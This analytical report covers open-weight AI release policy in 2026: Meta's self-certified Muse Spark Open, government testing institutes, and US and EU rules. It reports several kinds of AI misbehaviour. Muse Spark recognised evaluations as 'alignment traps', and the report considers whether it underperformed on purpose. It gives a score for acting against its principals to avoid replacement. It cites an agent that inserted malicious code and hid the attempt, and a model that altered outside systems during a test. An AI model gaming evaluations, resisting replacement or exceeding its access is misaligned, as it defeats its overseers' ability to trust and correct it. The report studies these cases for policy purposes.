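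A month without incidents is weak evidence, for the same reasons as any short clean record. It is even weaker evidence about what would have happened if Mythos's weights had escaped in April. By the time GLM-5.3 came out, the partners in Anthropic's Project Glasswing had spent months using Mythos to find and fix flaws, whereas in April attackers would have had the weights before that work was done.

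The reply is sound when the new model is no more capable, no cheaper and no easier to misuse than one already available. Refusing to publish it would deprive users of its benefits and barely inconvenience an attacker. But this shows only that the model adds little risk. The total risk may still be high, and may grow each time a developer releases a model that exceeds the baseline.

A withheld model can become safer to open because defenders have improved, or opening it can add less risk only because someone else has released an equally capable model. Thinking Machines allows for the first case when it writes that a model held back today can become less risky as the world around it changes. A parity condition can be met by the release of a comparable model, even if defenders are no better prepared.

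One remedy is to set a fixed ceiling as well. Parity would be enough below it, but above it the developer would also have to show that defences had improved, however many similar models were already available. A developer that respected the ceiling while others ignored it would sometimes withhold a useful model for little gain in safety, so the ceiling should apply only where the possible harm is severe.

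Some improvements in defence are measurable. In October, Epoch AI reported using GLM-5.3 to exploit the delay between Firefox's security fixes becoming public and reaching users. The model turned the fixes into working attacks on six releases, for about $1,000 each. If Firefox's makers shortened that delay, outsiders could confirm it from the dates without access to any developer's model.

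## Muse Spark in 2026: the developer certifies itself

In October 2026 Meta published the weights of a version of Muse Spark, a model it had kept closed in April. It said the model had met the thresholds in its own safety framework. Meta had written the thresholds, run the tests and made the decision, and it named no outside tester in its announcement. Thinking Machines had at least brought in four organisations before it opened Inkling.

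### From closed to open in six months

For years, Meta was the best-known American publisher of open weights through its Llama models. On 8 April 2026, it launched Muse Spark without releasing its weights, which it had never done with a frontier model, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Muse Spark is its first frontier model*. In its full *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, published 20 days later, Meta judged that the model's chemical and biological abilities probably reached "high risk" before safeguards. With safeguards, it put the remaining risk at "moderate or lower" and used the model in its chatbot, Meta AI. In May, Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, called the model unsuitable for open release.

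The next versions looked no safer without safeguards. In June, Meta still could not rule out high chemical and biological risk for a variant of the model (*Muse Spark Contemplating Safety and Preparedness Report*, 2026). In July, it kept that rating for version 1.1 and could no longer rule out high risk in hacking (*Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report*, 2026).

Meta released version 1.2 on 5 August, again with closed weights, and promised five days later to open them. Patience (2026), in *Meta Reopens Its Models*, points out that Meta had not mentioned open weights at the launch. According to Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026), the weights were due in the "coming weeks". They took more than nine weeks to arrive. In the meantime, Meta released version 1.3 and would not say whether it would open that one too, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*.

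On 15 October, Meta released Muse Spark Open, a model with 816 billion parameters that uses 42 billion at a time. PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) identifies it as version 1.2. Meta wrote in *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) that it had given the model additional safety training because open weights carry their own risks, and had then tested it for the most severe risks. According to Meta, the model "met the thresholds our framework requires for release". The announcement referred readers to the model card for detailed results and said a full evaluation report would be "available soon".

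Seven weeks later, there was no sign that the full report had appeared or that an outside group had retrained the weights to look for dangerous abilities. Anyone who finds a problem in the report when it does appear will find it after people have already copied the weights.

Irregular, an outside company that tests models' hacking skills, had tested earlier versions. It reported on the first model in *Assessing Meta's Muse Spark Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* and on the next in *Assessing Muse Spark 1.1 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*. Those models were closed, so the results don't cover the extra safety training or what happens when somebody reverses it.

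### Meta's thresholds

Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, dated 7 April 2026, covers three dangers: chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, and loss of control over AI. For each, Meta lists catastrophic outcomes and the scenarios that could lead to them. In one scenario, a small group with little or moderate skill learns enough to do the complex laboratory work needed for a known weapon. Meta grades a model before adding safeguards, and the grade determines what Meta may do next.

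| Grade | What the model could do | What Meta may do |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate or lower | Not contribute substantially to any scenario | Deploy it |
| High | Contribute substantially to a scenario if deployed | Deploy it only if safeguards bring the risk down to moderate or lower |
| Critical | Contribute substantially during development, or uniquely enable a scenario in a way Meta cannot mitigate | Continue development only if the risk is acceptable; deploy on the same terms as High |

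To "contribute substantially" means to be a material factor in the outcome. In the first version of the framework, from February 2025, the test was whether a model would "uniquely enable" a scenario, so the April revision made the High grade easier to reach. The revision also softened the instruction for High from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations", and Muse Spark's launch relied on the new wording.

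Some of Meta's thresholds are numerical. For hacking, Meta starts with simple exercises and gives the model ten attempts at each. A model that solves fewer than 75% in every category is rated moderate or lower. A model that reaches 75% in any category goes on to harder tests, such as breaking into a company-sized network without setting off an alarm. For biology, Meta gives no equivalent score for ability, but it gives an example threshold for refusals. The model should refuse or answer safely at least 80% of the time on a set of questions about biological weapons, and 40% of the time when the user tries typical tricks. OpenAI disclosed less than this for gpt-oss.

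The 40% figure would be low for an open model. If a trick works 60% of the time and attempts are independent, at least one of three attempts will succeed about 94% of the time. Meta might notice repeated attempts on its own service, but nobody monitors a copy on a private machine. Meta says it may raise the figures where the form of release increases the risk, but does not say in the October announcement whether it did.

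### Who decides

The chief AI officer and the director of alignment and risk, whom the chief AI officer supervises, hold most of the authority. They assign the grade and decide whether to approve the model. Employees can report breaches of the framework in confidence, and Meta promises to protect them from retaliation. But the reports go to the same two people and an internal governance team, so a complaint that a model was wrongly approved would go partly to the people who approved it.

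Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, proposed a further check in August. In Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, he wrote that nobody, including himself, should decide alone how to deploy superintelligence. Meta's independent directors would therefore approve the safety criteria for releasing models and review whether each release met them.

This would be an improvement because it would separate the people who approve the criteria from the people who build the models, but it is still some way from outside verification. Directors owe their duties to the company, which Zuckerberg controls, and they would probably depend on its staff for evidence. Zuckerberg did not say that they could block a release or would publish their findings. Muse Spark Open was an obvious first case, but Meta did not mention the directors when it announced the model, so outsiders don't know whether the directors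 reviewed it.

### Whether open release faces a stricter test

Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) says that the same thresholds apply to open models, models behind an API and closed models. Open models are supposed to face harder tests, however. Meta tests closed models against attackers who can only send prompts, and for open weights it adds attackers who can train the model further. Meta also promises to train the model in dangerous subjects before opening it, to estimate the most it could do, and to update its safety report promptly when a closed model becomes open.

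This test should be very hard to pass for a model that reaches High before safeguards. In July Meta brought version 1.1 down to moderate by making the model refuse dangerous requests, looking for users who persistently misused it, and tracking activity over long periods. The last two safeguards work only while Meta runs the model. Refusals trained into the weights survive a download, but attackers can remove them quickly and cheaply. Meta's announcement directs customers to software for retraining Muse Spark Open. Legitimate users need this software, but attackers can use it too.

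"Met the thresholds" could therefore describe two different results. Meta may have trained the model as hard as it could in biology and hacking and found that it stayed below High, as OpenAI reported for gpt-oss. That would be good evidence. Or the model, as shipped, may have refused nearly everything it should have, which would reveal little about what people can do with the weights. Meta's remark that the results "demonstrate strong safeguards" fits either result.

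### What changed after May

Something must have changed between Wang's statement in May and the release in October, and there are four candidates.

| Possible change | Public evidence | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| The model | Version 1.1 was more capable than the first | Scores for Muse Spark Open without refusals, beside those of earlier versions |
| The safeguards | Meta added safety training | Refusals and abilities after hostile retraining |
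| The threshold | The framework has a new title | A change log comparing it with April's version |
| The comparison | Stronger open models have come out | Scores for named open models on the same tests |

A weaker model is the least likely explanation, unless Meta deliberately removed dangerous knowledge. Between April and July, Muse Spark's success rate on Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, rose from 65.4% to 92.9%, and its virology troubleshooting score rose slightly, from 49.7 to 52.0. Version 1.1 was still poor at realistic attacks, scoring 0.5% on a test of long operations on which OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 26%. But nothing in these results suggests that the next version would be safer to release.

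Meta says the safeguards changed. How much this matters depends on whether the new training resists removal. Test results after 100, 1,000 and 10,000 steps of retraining meant to remove the safeguards would show whether it does, and outsiders could repeat the tests on the published weights.

The threshold may also have changed. Meta's document was called the "Advanced AI Scaling Framework" in April, and the October announcement cites a "Meta Superintelligence Scaling Framework". The new title may not have changed the rules, but when Meta last renamed its framework, in April, it also rewrote the consequences of a High grade. This is the easiest of the four to check, because Meta has promised to record its reasons for each revision in a change log.

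By October people could download Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, neither of which was open in May. Meta kept Muse Spark closed, though it might have reasoned, like Thinking Machines, that one more open model would add little. Its April figures already gave that argument some support. On tests of the obstacles that usually stop people from making weapons, one unnamed open model scored 56.3 on biological threats against Muse Spark's 50.0. The two tied at 92.0 on carrying out an operation, and Muse Spark led by 66.7 to 53.3 on chemical threats.

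A parity argument would also be hard to reconcile with the April framework, which considers what people could not achieve without general-purpose AI, so the existence of another dangerous open model is no reason to lower a grade. If Meta did rely on parity in October, it applied a different release condition from the one it published in April, and it would have to name the models before anyone could check the claim.

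### A model that recognises tests

Even a complete set of results would leave the problem of evaluation awareness, which is a model's recognition that it is being tested. Meta reported in April that Apollo Research, one of its outside testers, had found the highest rate of evaluation awareness Apollo had ever observed in Muse Spark. According to The Decoder, the model labelled test scenarios "alignment traps" and gave being under evaluation as a reason for behaving honestly.

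This makes a pass weaker evidence of safety, because a test is useful only if the model behaves the same way when it isn't being tested. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a model has a dangerous tendency, and that a test would expose the tendency 80% of the time. If a harmless model always passes, a pass lowers the chance to about 5%. Now suppose that a dangerous model recognises half of the tests and behaves well in those. The test then exposes the tendency 40% of the time, and a pass lowers the chance only to about 13%.

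Meta followed up Apollo's finding and saw signs that awareness of being tested had affected the model's behaviour in 3 of 20 evaluations. None of the three concerned dangerous abilities or influenced the launch. Most of the affected tests were external and used public material that may have been in the model's training data. On Meta's private tests of dangerous abilities, the model almost never mentioned being tested, and Meta found too little evidence to conclude that the model was underperforming on purpose.

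Another result is mildly reassuring. When testers asked directly whether a situation was a test, Muse Spark scored 42.9, about the same as GPT-5.4 and far below Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro at 90.4. It may have commented on tests more often than other models without being better at spotting them. A model that recognised tests without mentioning it would be more worrying, because testers would have no comments to count. Meta conceded that behavioural tests alone could not rule out a model clever enough to make the whole evaluation look credible.

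In April, Muse Spark scored 47.7% on a test of whether a model acts against the people it works for, for instance to avoid replacement. Meta's framework gives at most 50% as an example of an acceptable score, so a small distortion could have decided whether the model met that limit. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored zero. Meta dated the framework the day before it launched the model, so it may well have known the score when it chose the limit. There is no evidence that Meta chose the limit to fit the score, but a limit set by an outside body, or published months earlier, would have removed the doubt. Version 1.1 scored 1.1%, well below the limit.

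Hostile retraining removes some of this uncertainty for open weights, because rewarding a model for completing dangerous tasks should also train it not to hold back. Outsiders can also look inside the model for signs that it has recognised a test, but only after the weights are released. Apollo probably could not do this with the hosted version.

### What gives public disclosure force

A company's statement about its own model is more credible if the company can be penalized when the statement is false. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect on 1 January 2026, makes such penalties possible. It covers developers that train models with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and places the heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million.

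These large developers must publish a safety framework, follow it and review it every year. If they change it materially, they have 30 days to publish the new version with their reasons. By the day they deploy a new or substantially modified frontier model, they must publish a transparency report that summarises their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and the extent to which third-party evaluators took part. They must also send the state's emergency services office a summary of the risks from models they use internally, every three months by default.

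SB 53 does not require a developer to use outside evaluators, so a developer may lawfully report that it used none. The law also lets the developer put the required information in a model card. Meta published a model card with the weights, so its promise of a fuller report later does not indicate that it broke the law.

The law bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and, for large developers, about whether they followed their frameworks. It exempts reasonable statements made in good faith. Only the state's attorney general can enforce these rules, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. Patience puts Meta's planned capital spending for 2026 at at least $130 billion, or $1 million about every four minutes. Meta would probably worry more about an investigation that forced it to hand over its test records than about the fine.

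Muse Spark Open may not have used enough training compute to meet the law's threshold of 10^26 operations. By the usual rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per active parameter for each token. With 42 billion active parameters, Meta would need about 400 trillion tokens to reach the threshold, many times more than developers usually report. Reinforcement learning and other later training also count, and Meta doesn't give a total in its announcement. If the model falls below the threshold, the law requires no transparency report for it. The ban on misleading statements about the framework could still apply if Meta has trained at least one model above the threshold, because the ban applies to the company.

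The law's future is also uncertain. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order cannot repeal a state law, but a court ruling or an act of Congress could override one.

The force of a disclosure depends largely on how specific it is. An attorney general would struggle to prove that "strong safeguards" was false. Suppose Meta had written instead that the model still refused 90% of dangerous requests after 5,000 steps of retraining with a named method. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power could test that, and a wrong figure would be embarrassing and possibly illegal. Outsiders can't run this kind of check on a closed model. Releasing the weights makes it possible, but a developer gains little credibility from this if its claims are too vague to test.

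### The case for self-certification, and against it

Zuckerberg's main argument is speed. In the August letter, he wrote that a lead of even two months is extremely valuable and that slowing American releases by a month could help foreign rivals overtake them. An outside audit can easily take that long. Meta also knows more about the model than any auditor could quickly learn, since it has the training records and, for version 1.1, had already built a copy without refusal training to measure what the model could do.

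The accountability argument for self-certification has some merit. Meta's framework names the officers who answer for each release. If an outside body certified a model and people then misused it, the company and the certifier could each blame the other. Meta has also published awkward findings while certifying its own models. Its April report included the High grade, Apollo's result and the finding that a persistent attacker could bypass the first model's safeguards more often than those of GPT-5.4 or Claude Opus 4.6.

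The August promise is the main reason for doubt. Meta launched version 1.2 as a closed model and five days later promised to open it, before announcing any finding that the weights were safe to publish. Patience interpreted the sudden reversal as a response to events and noted that Meta's wording, "an open weight version", allowed it to withhold something. Even so, whoever ran the later tests knew that a failure would embarrass the chief executive. Meta also had less to lose from publishing than its rivals, because it earns its money from advertising, not from selling access to models.

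Zuckerberg's approach to biology does not suit open weights either. He argues in the letter that people have rarely used their existing ability to make harmful compounds, and that Meta and others should adjust their strategy if harmful cases start to appear. A company can do that with a hosted model, but once it has published a model's weights, it can adjust its strategy only for later models.

Meta has kept a more advanced model, Muse Wonder, closed. *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* (Kitson, 2026) reported that Wang cited security and performance as the reasons. This is some evidence that Meta's process is more than a formality. But "performance" could be a commercial reason, so outsiders can't tell whether Muse Wonder failed a safety test or Meta preferred to keep its best product to itself.

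Meta has since agreed to hire outside auditors under the White House Accord, a set of voluntary commitments. It could have gained much of the benefit of an outside audit for Muse Spark Open by publishing its full report three weeks before the weights. More than nine weeks passed between the promise and the release, so there was time to do this. Outside specialists could then have questioned the results while it was still possible to withhold the model, and Meta would have kept the final decision.

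## Government institutes in the United States and Britain

Meta opened Muse Spark on its own authority. CAISI and UK AISI are two obvious candidates to check such a decision, since they test models for the American and British governments and don't sell any themselves. Both can measure whether a model is more capable than those already open. But neither has a legal right to demand a model, and there is no public record of either approving or blocking a release.

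### Powers and access

CAISI belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a part of the US Commerce Department that develops technical standards and doesn't license AI models. CAISI sees unreleased models because developers agree to supply them. Anthropic and OpenAI signed the first agreements in August 2024, and CAISI has since renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. Google, Microsoft, and xAI signed in May 2026.

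Developers frequently give CAISI versions of their models with safeguards reduced or removed, and their agreements with CAISI allow testing in classified environments, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. A verifier of open weights needs much the same access, because anyone who downloads a model can remove its safeguards. By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models not yet released.

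CAISI has published only a few of these evaluations. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI did not provide for public transparency about testing. CAISI can, however, download and test Chinese open models without an agreement. It can therefore say the most about models whose weights are already public, when its findings can no longer affect the decision to release the weights.

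UK AISI is part of Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The government set it up in 2023 as a research body, not a regulator, and said then that the institute would not designate models as safe or take responsibility for release decisions. It relies on developers' cooperation to test unreleased models, but it can test open models once their weights are published, as it planned to do with Kimi K3 in July 2026.

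UK AISI publishes findings that embarrass developers. MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, cites its report that an agent running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project and then to conceal the attempt. That is a good sign of independence, but it doesn't establish that UK AISI could publish over a developer's objection.

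The nearest thing to a government block came in June 2026, under export law rather than any power of CAISI's. According to Fortune's *White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026), the US government used export controls to effectively take Fable 5 and Mythos 5 off the market, then worked with Anthropic to strengthen their security before they returned. The government might be able to use the same power to stop an American company from posting weights on a public website, since people abroad could download them.

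### US policy from 2024 to the Accord

*Policy Approaches*, a chapter of a 2024 report by the US telecommunications agency NTIA, compares restricting, monitoring and promoting open weights. To restrict them, the government could require developers to widen access in stages while they assessed the risks, or have an agency review and approve model licences before the weights were released.

NTIA also quotes a proposal from Anthony Barrett that developers first offer restricted access and publish the weights only if "no substantial risks or harms have emerged over a sufficient time period". The quoted passage doesn't say how long that period should be or who would judge whether such risks or harms had emerged.

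Restrictions might keep models trained on dangerous biological data from people who would misuse them. But NTIA warned that restrictions could hinder safety research and push investment abroad, and that the risks would persist if other countries didn't adopt similar rules. Some commenters argued that the US Constitution protects publishing weights as a form of speech, but others dispute this. NTIA recommended that the government build its own capacity to research and evaluate these models, and did not call for immediate restrictions.

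On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which asks developers of the most capable models to let the government examine them for 30 days before other trusted partners get access. The Congressional Research Service describes the scheme as voluntary and less strict than licensing. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) says the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), an intelligence agency, decides which models the scheme covers. The NSA makes this decision using a classified benchmark of hacking ability. According to Breaking Defense (2026), companies can decline the review but can't opt out of the NSA's oversight.

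The order gave CAISI's parent, NIST, only a supporting role. The order also focused on hacking, whereas the hardest question about gpt-oss and the first Muse Spark was whether they could help someone make a biological weapon. A model could therefore pass such a review and still be unsafe to release with open weights.

Officials presented the finished framework to companies on 4 August but refused to publish it. Tech Brew's *The White House sets open weights free* reports that the framework covers only closed, "state-of-the-art" models that pose a national security risk. According to Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*, officials told companies that open models were exempt for now but might be added later.

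Tech Brew suggests two reasons for the exemption. Users can strip the safeguards from open weights, which would make reviewing those safeguards fairly pointless, and the administration wants more American open models to compete with Chinese ones. The first is a poor reason to skip testing altogether, because a review of what the model can do without safeguards would be more useful for open weights than for a hosted model, whose developer can still add protections after launch.

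The exemption may not help every company that makes open models. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) found that some of these companies didn't know whether they could submit a model voluntarily. Some feared that customers would prefer closed models that looked "government-approved".

The secrecy drew wider criticism. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank, told Mitchell that there might be good reasons to classify the benchmark, but none to hide how the programme works. In September, ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked the administration to publish the framework so that Congress could draw on it when writing AI law. "Passes the federal review" would be nearly useless as a release condition while the rules are secret, because outsiders could learn that a model had passed but not what passing required.

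The White House Accord on Super Intelligence followed on 29 September. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Musk's xAI, now part of SpaceX, agreed to four layers of control, which Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes:

1. Internal controls monitor a model's abilities and behaviour during training and deployment.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
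3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board oversees all of this and receives the auditors' reports.

Trump called the agreement "morally binding", but it creates no legal duty. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) calls it industry self-regulation and notes a vague reference to possible future laws. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed it but called it only "a start".

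Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, reports that each company agreed to form its internal team, hire its auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls by 31 December. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies aim to hold a board committee meeting on compliance by the same date. They set no date for the auditors to finish.

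Meta and Nvidia both publish open weights, so their auditors could examine models that the companies later open. But published accounts of the Accord mention no check that a company must pass before it publishes weights. Auditors assess whether a company's controls work, and some of the most important controls, such as watching for misuse and closing accounts, stop working on a downloaded copy. A company could get a good audit of its hosted service and then open a model that the audit had barely covered.

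The Accord also leaves out many of the companies that matter most. Its six companies don't include Thinking Machines, any Chinese developer, or Amazon, whose Ergo was the best American open model in early December.

### What CAISI's tests have shown

CAISI's evaluations of Chinese models are the best public evidence of what it could do as a verifier. In September 2025 it compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones, including gpt-oss, on 19 benchmarks. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that the best American model solved over 20% more of the software and hacking tasks than the best DeepSeek model. When testers used a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American reference models. The capability result is more relevant to the risk of open weights than the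 jailbreak result, because users can remove even good safeguards from an open model.

DeepSeek's own results put DeepSeek V4 Pro at about parity with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were two months old when CAISI evaluated V4 Pro in April 2026. CAISI (2026) found that V4 Pro performed more like GPT-5, which was eight months old.

CAISI combined scores from nine benchmarks in five fields with a method borrowed from school testing. It treats each model as a student with an ability θ and each task as an exam question with a difficulty δ. The chance that the model solves the task is

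p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

The software finds the model abilities and task difficulties that best fit the results, then converts each model's ability to a score on which each additional 200 points triples the odds of success. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 999 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. On a task that V4 Pro would solve half the time, Opus 4.6 would therefore succeed about three-quarters of the time and GPT-5.5 about 93% of the time.

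The gap depended on which test CAISI used. On GPQA-Diamond, a public set of science questions, V4 Pro scored 90% and Opus 4.6 scored 91%. On PortBench, a software test that CAISI built and kept private, V4 Pro scored 44% and Opus 4.6 scored 60%.

An American company wanting to open a model as capable as GPT-5.4 that month could have cited DeepSeek's figures to argue that an equally capable open model already existed. CAISI's figures would have contradicted that claim.

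CAISI chose its benchmarks before seeing the results, so it couldn't pick the ones that made DeepSeek look worst. It also reproduced DeepSeek's published score on GPQA-Diamond, to rule out that it was running the model badly. Its estimate agrees with the independent analysis of 17 benchmarks that put open models eight to ten months behind on private tests.

Z.AI's GLM-5.2 came closer to the leading models. CAISI (2026) judged its general ability similar to that of a closed model released six months earlier, and its hacking ability similar to that of Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. UK AISI also found a four-month gap on short hacking tasks. CAISI warned that its safeguard tests measured only resistance to clever prompts, so it would also have to test the model after adversarial fine-tuning to inform a release decision.

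### Testing Kimi K3 before its weights came out

Kimi K3 was the closest the two institutes came to checking an open release in advance. UK AISI and CAISI published joint results on 23 July 2026, a week after Moonshot launched the model and four days before the weights were due to be released.

On ExploitBench, a set of 41 real flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser, K3 scored 32%. GLM-5.2, the open model that CAISI had rated best at hacking in June, scored 24%. K3 never gained the ability to run arbitrary code on the target, while the best closed models did so on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws. In a simulated attack on a company network, K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of these tasks.

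Moonshot had promised only a publication date, so it had no parity condition to meet. If it had promised to wait until an equally capable hacking model was open, these results would have counted against publishing K3. K3 was well behind the leading closed models but ahead of the best open one, and marginal risk depends on the comparison with open models.

The evidence was thin, however. Because of the way Moonshot hosted the model, the institutes could run only some of their tests, and they based K3's overall hacking score on ExploitBench alone. K3 completed the network attack in one of ten attempts, which is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from under 1% to about 45%. The simulation also had no active defenders and included a planted route for the attacker. K3's nine failures are also hard to interpret because better software or further training might have turned some into successes,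 as with gpt-oss.

### The dispute over mandatory testing

Kimi K3's launch prompted US officials to consider restricting Chinese open models, and Microsoft led an industry letter against limits on open weights. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, counted 235 companies among the signatories, including Nvidia, Amazon and, later, OpenAI. Microsoft (2026) and the other signatories argued that American leadership depends on a strong open ecosystem rather than a single frontier model. They also argued that closed models aren't inherently safe, because they can fail in ways outsiders can't detect, while many researchers can examine an open model and improve its safeguards.

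Anthropic didn't sign. In a statement Anthropic published on 27 July, Amodei denied ever wanting a ban on open weights and called open models without dangerous abilities "a public good". He argued for mandatory safety tests before release for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed. Whether an open model is too risky would then depend on its test results rather than on a general view about openness.

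Amodei doubted the letter's claim that wide access helps defenders more than attackers. In biology, a capable model might help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly, while mass-producing a defence takes years even if everything goes well. In hacking, open models may well help defenders, as Hugging Face found when it used one after its own break-in. The letter's argument is therefore much stronger for some dangers than others, which is a good reason to test for each separately.

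Mandatory testing need not include a government veto. In June, OpenAI proposed compulsory federal evaluations but argued that regulators should not decide whether a company may deploy a model, according to CSO Online's *OpenAI responds to White House executive order on AI governance* (2026). This would suit hosted models, since a company could still withdraw a model after the government published a bad result. With open weights, a bad result would help only if the government published it before the company released the weights. Even without a veto, a company would find it hard to release a model a week after CAISI announced that the model was much more dangerous than anything already available.

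MacCarthy wants the US review to cover open models and to ban those that fail. One example is Meta's Muse Spark. Version 1.1, a closed model, accessed the internet during a hacking test and altered another company's systems. MacCarthy argued that Meta's plan to publish the weights of version 1.2 was no reason to exempt it from the same scrutiny.

The government should test an open model with its safeguards already removed, as CAISI often does with closed models. This would answer the usual objection that testing an open model's safeguards is pointless when anyone can remove them. MacCarthy instead replies that people can also remove a closed model's safeguards by fine-tuning it, or get around them by training another model on its answers. This reply is weak because the developer of a closed model can monitor fine-tuning on its own service and cut off a customer.

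Critics also say that a ban would stop only law-abiding users. MacCarthy answers that the government could act against the websites that host the model files and the cloud companies that run the models. That might work fairly well for a model as large as Kimi K3, which few people can run at home, but badly for a small one. It would do little about hosts and users abroad, so MacCarthy, like Amodei, concludes that controls would need China's cooperation. MacCarthy would make safety testing a condition of selling any model in the United States, and thinks the exemption for open models gives away bargaining power.

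The strongest political charge against mandatory testing is regulatory capture, in which companies shape rules to protect themselves from competition. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, was among those who accused Anthropic of using safety concerns to defend its business, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*. Anthropic sells access to closed models, and free open models take customers from it. Mandatory testing would also burden a small developer more than a company with a large safety team.

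However, Amodei supported proposals that would exempt less capable models, including those from start-ups and universities. The other side has commercial interests too. Nvidia sells chips to people who run open models, and MacCarthy attributes the exemption partly to a campaign that Nvidia helped lead. These interests are a reason to distrust each company's preferred threshold and to have a public body set it openly. The largest companies can more easily influence a threshold in their favor if officials discuss it with them in private and don't publish it.

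### Secret knowledge and political direction

A government institute can know things that no private evaluator can. Intelligence agencies know about unpublished software flaws and hostile states' methods, and specialists with security clearance can write biological test questions too dangerous to share with an ordinary contractor. Government information could also help verify a clean-record condition. Executive Order 14409 created a clearinghouse for information about AI-related vulnerabilities and threats, which, if it works, could collect reports of misuse that never appear in a developer's logs.

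Testing time is less of an obstacle than developers suggest. CAISI finished its full assessment of GLM-5.2 in 22 days, and the joint test of Kimi K3 took a week at most. A 30-day review before publication would leave time for similar tests, though probably not for a serious attempt at adversarial fine-tuning. Meta took more than 60 days to open Muse Spark after promising to do so.

Politics is a harder problem. NIST's announcement of the 2025 DeepSeek results quoted Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, who oversees CAISI, as saying that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI is dangerous. CAISI's superiors plainly wanted a particular result, though the tests may still have been fair. They also want more American open models. Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, has said the administration is "extremely interested" in ways to build them. CAISI would therefore be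 under pressure to find that an American model was safe to open, whereas in its published work so far it has mostly found fault with Chinese models.

Joint testing with UK AISI would help, because two governments are less likely to want the same answer, but the institutes would have to run separate tests. If both used the same benchmark, as they did for Kimi K3, a flaw in it would mislead them both. Britain also depends on American companies for early access to most leading models, so UK AISI has a reason to avoid offending them.

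Neither institute can make a foreign company delay the release of a model's weights. They tested Kimi K3 before its weights came out only because Moonshot had already put the model online and announced a date for releasing them. If Moonshot had published the weights the day it launched the model, as many developers do, the institutes could not have tested it beforehand.

The American government could do much more about American developers. In August Martijn Rasser of the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank, complained that no American law sets out a predictable way to check how secure the most advanced models are, according to TechCentral.ie. A law could give CAISI the right to test the exact weights that a company plans to publish, a fixed period in which to test them and a duty to announce its verdict before the release. It could also bar the commerce secretary from changing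 that verdict. CAISI already has most of the technical means to run such tests, but developers can currently choose not to ask for them.

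## The European Union's code of practice: outside evaluation as a duty

CAISI and UK AISI can test a model before its release only if the developer cooperates. European Union regulators have a legal right to demand access. Companies that sign the EU's voluntary code of practice also promise to bring in independent evaluators before they launch a powerful model. They may skip this step if the model is no riskier than an existing one, so the code contains something close to an official parity condition.

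### What the AI Act requires of open models

The EU's AI Act regulates general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. Under Article 53, a company that offers one in the EU must prepare technical documentation for regulators, inform developers who build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Constantin explains that free and open models are exempt from the first two duties. For a model to qualify, its developer must publish the weights and information about the model's architecture and use. The licence cannot forbid commercial use or limit the number of users, so even the mild rule for very large businesses in Kimi K2's licence might disqualify that model.

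The exemption does not apply to models with systemic risk, meaning those that rival the most advanced models and could cause serious harm across the EU. The Act presumes that a model is this advanced if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Muse Spark Open would reach the EU threshold after training on about 40 trillion tokens, and some developers report training on nearly that many. The European Commission can also designate other models, and it says a model's autonomy or use of tools can be decisive.

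Publishing a model's weights and architecture gives other developers much of the information that documentation would contain, but it doesn't show whether the model can help someone build a weapon. The EU's lawmakers wrote in the Act's preamble that an open licence is not a sufficient reason to excuse a model with systemic risk from the Act's obligations. Article 55 therefore requires developers of such models, open or closed, to test them (including by attacking them), reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft.

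### The AI Office's powers

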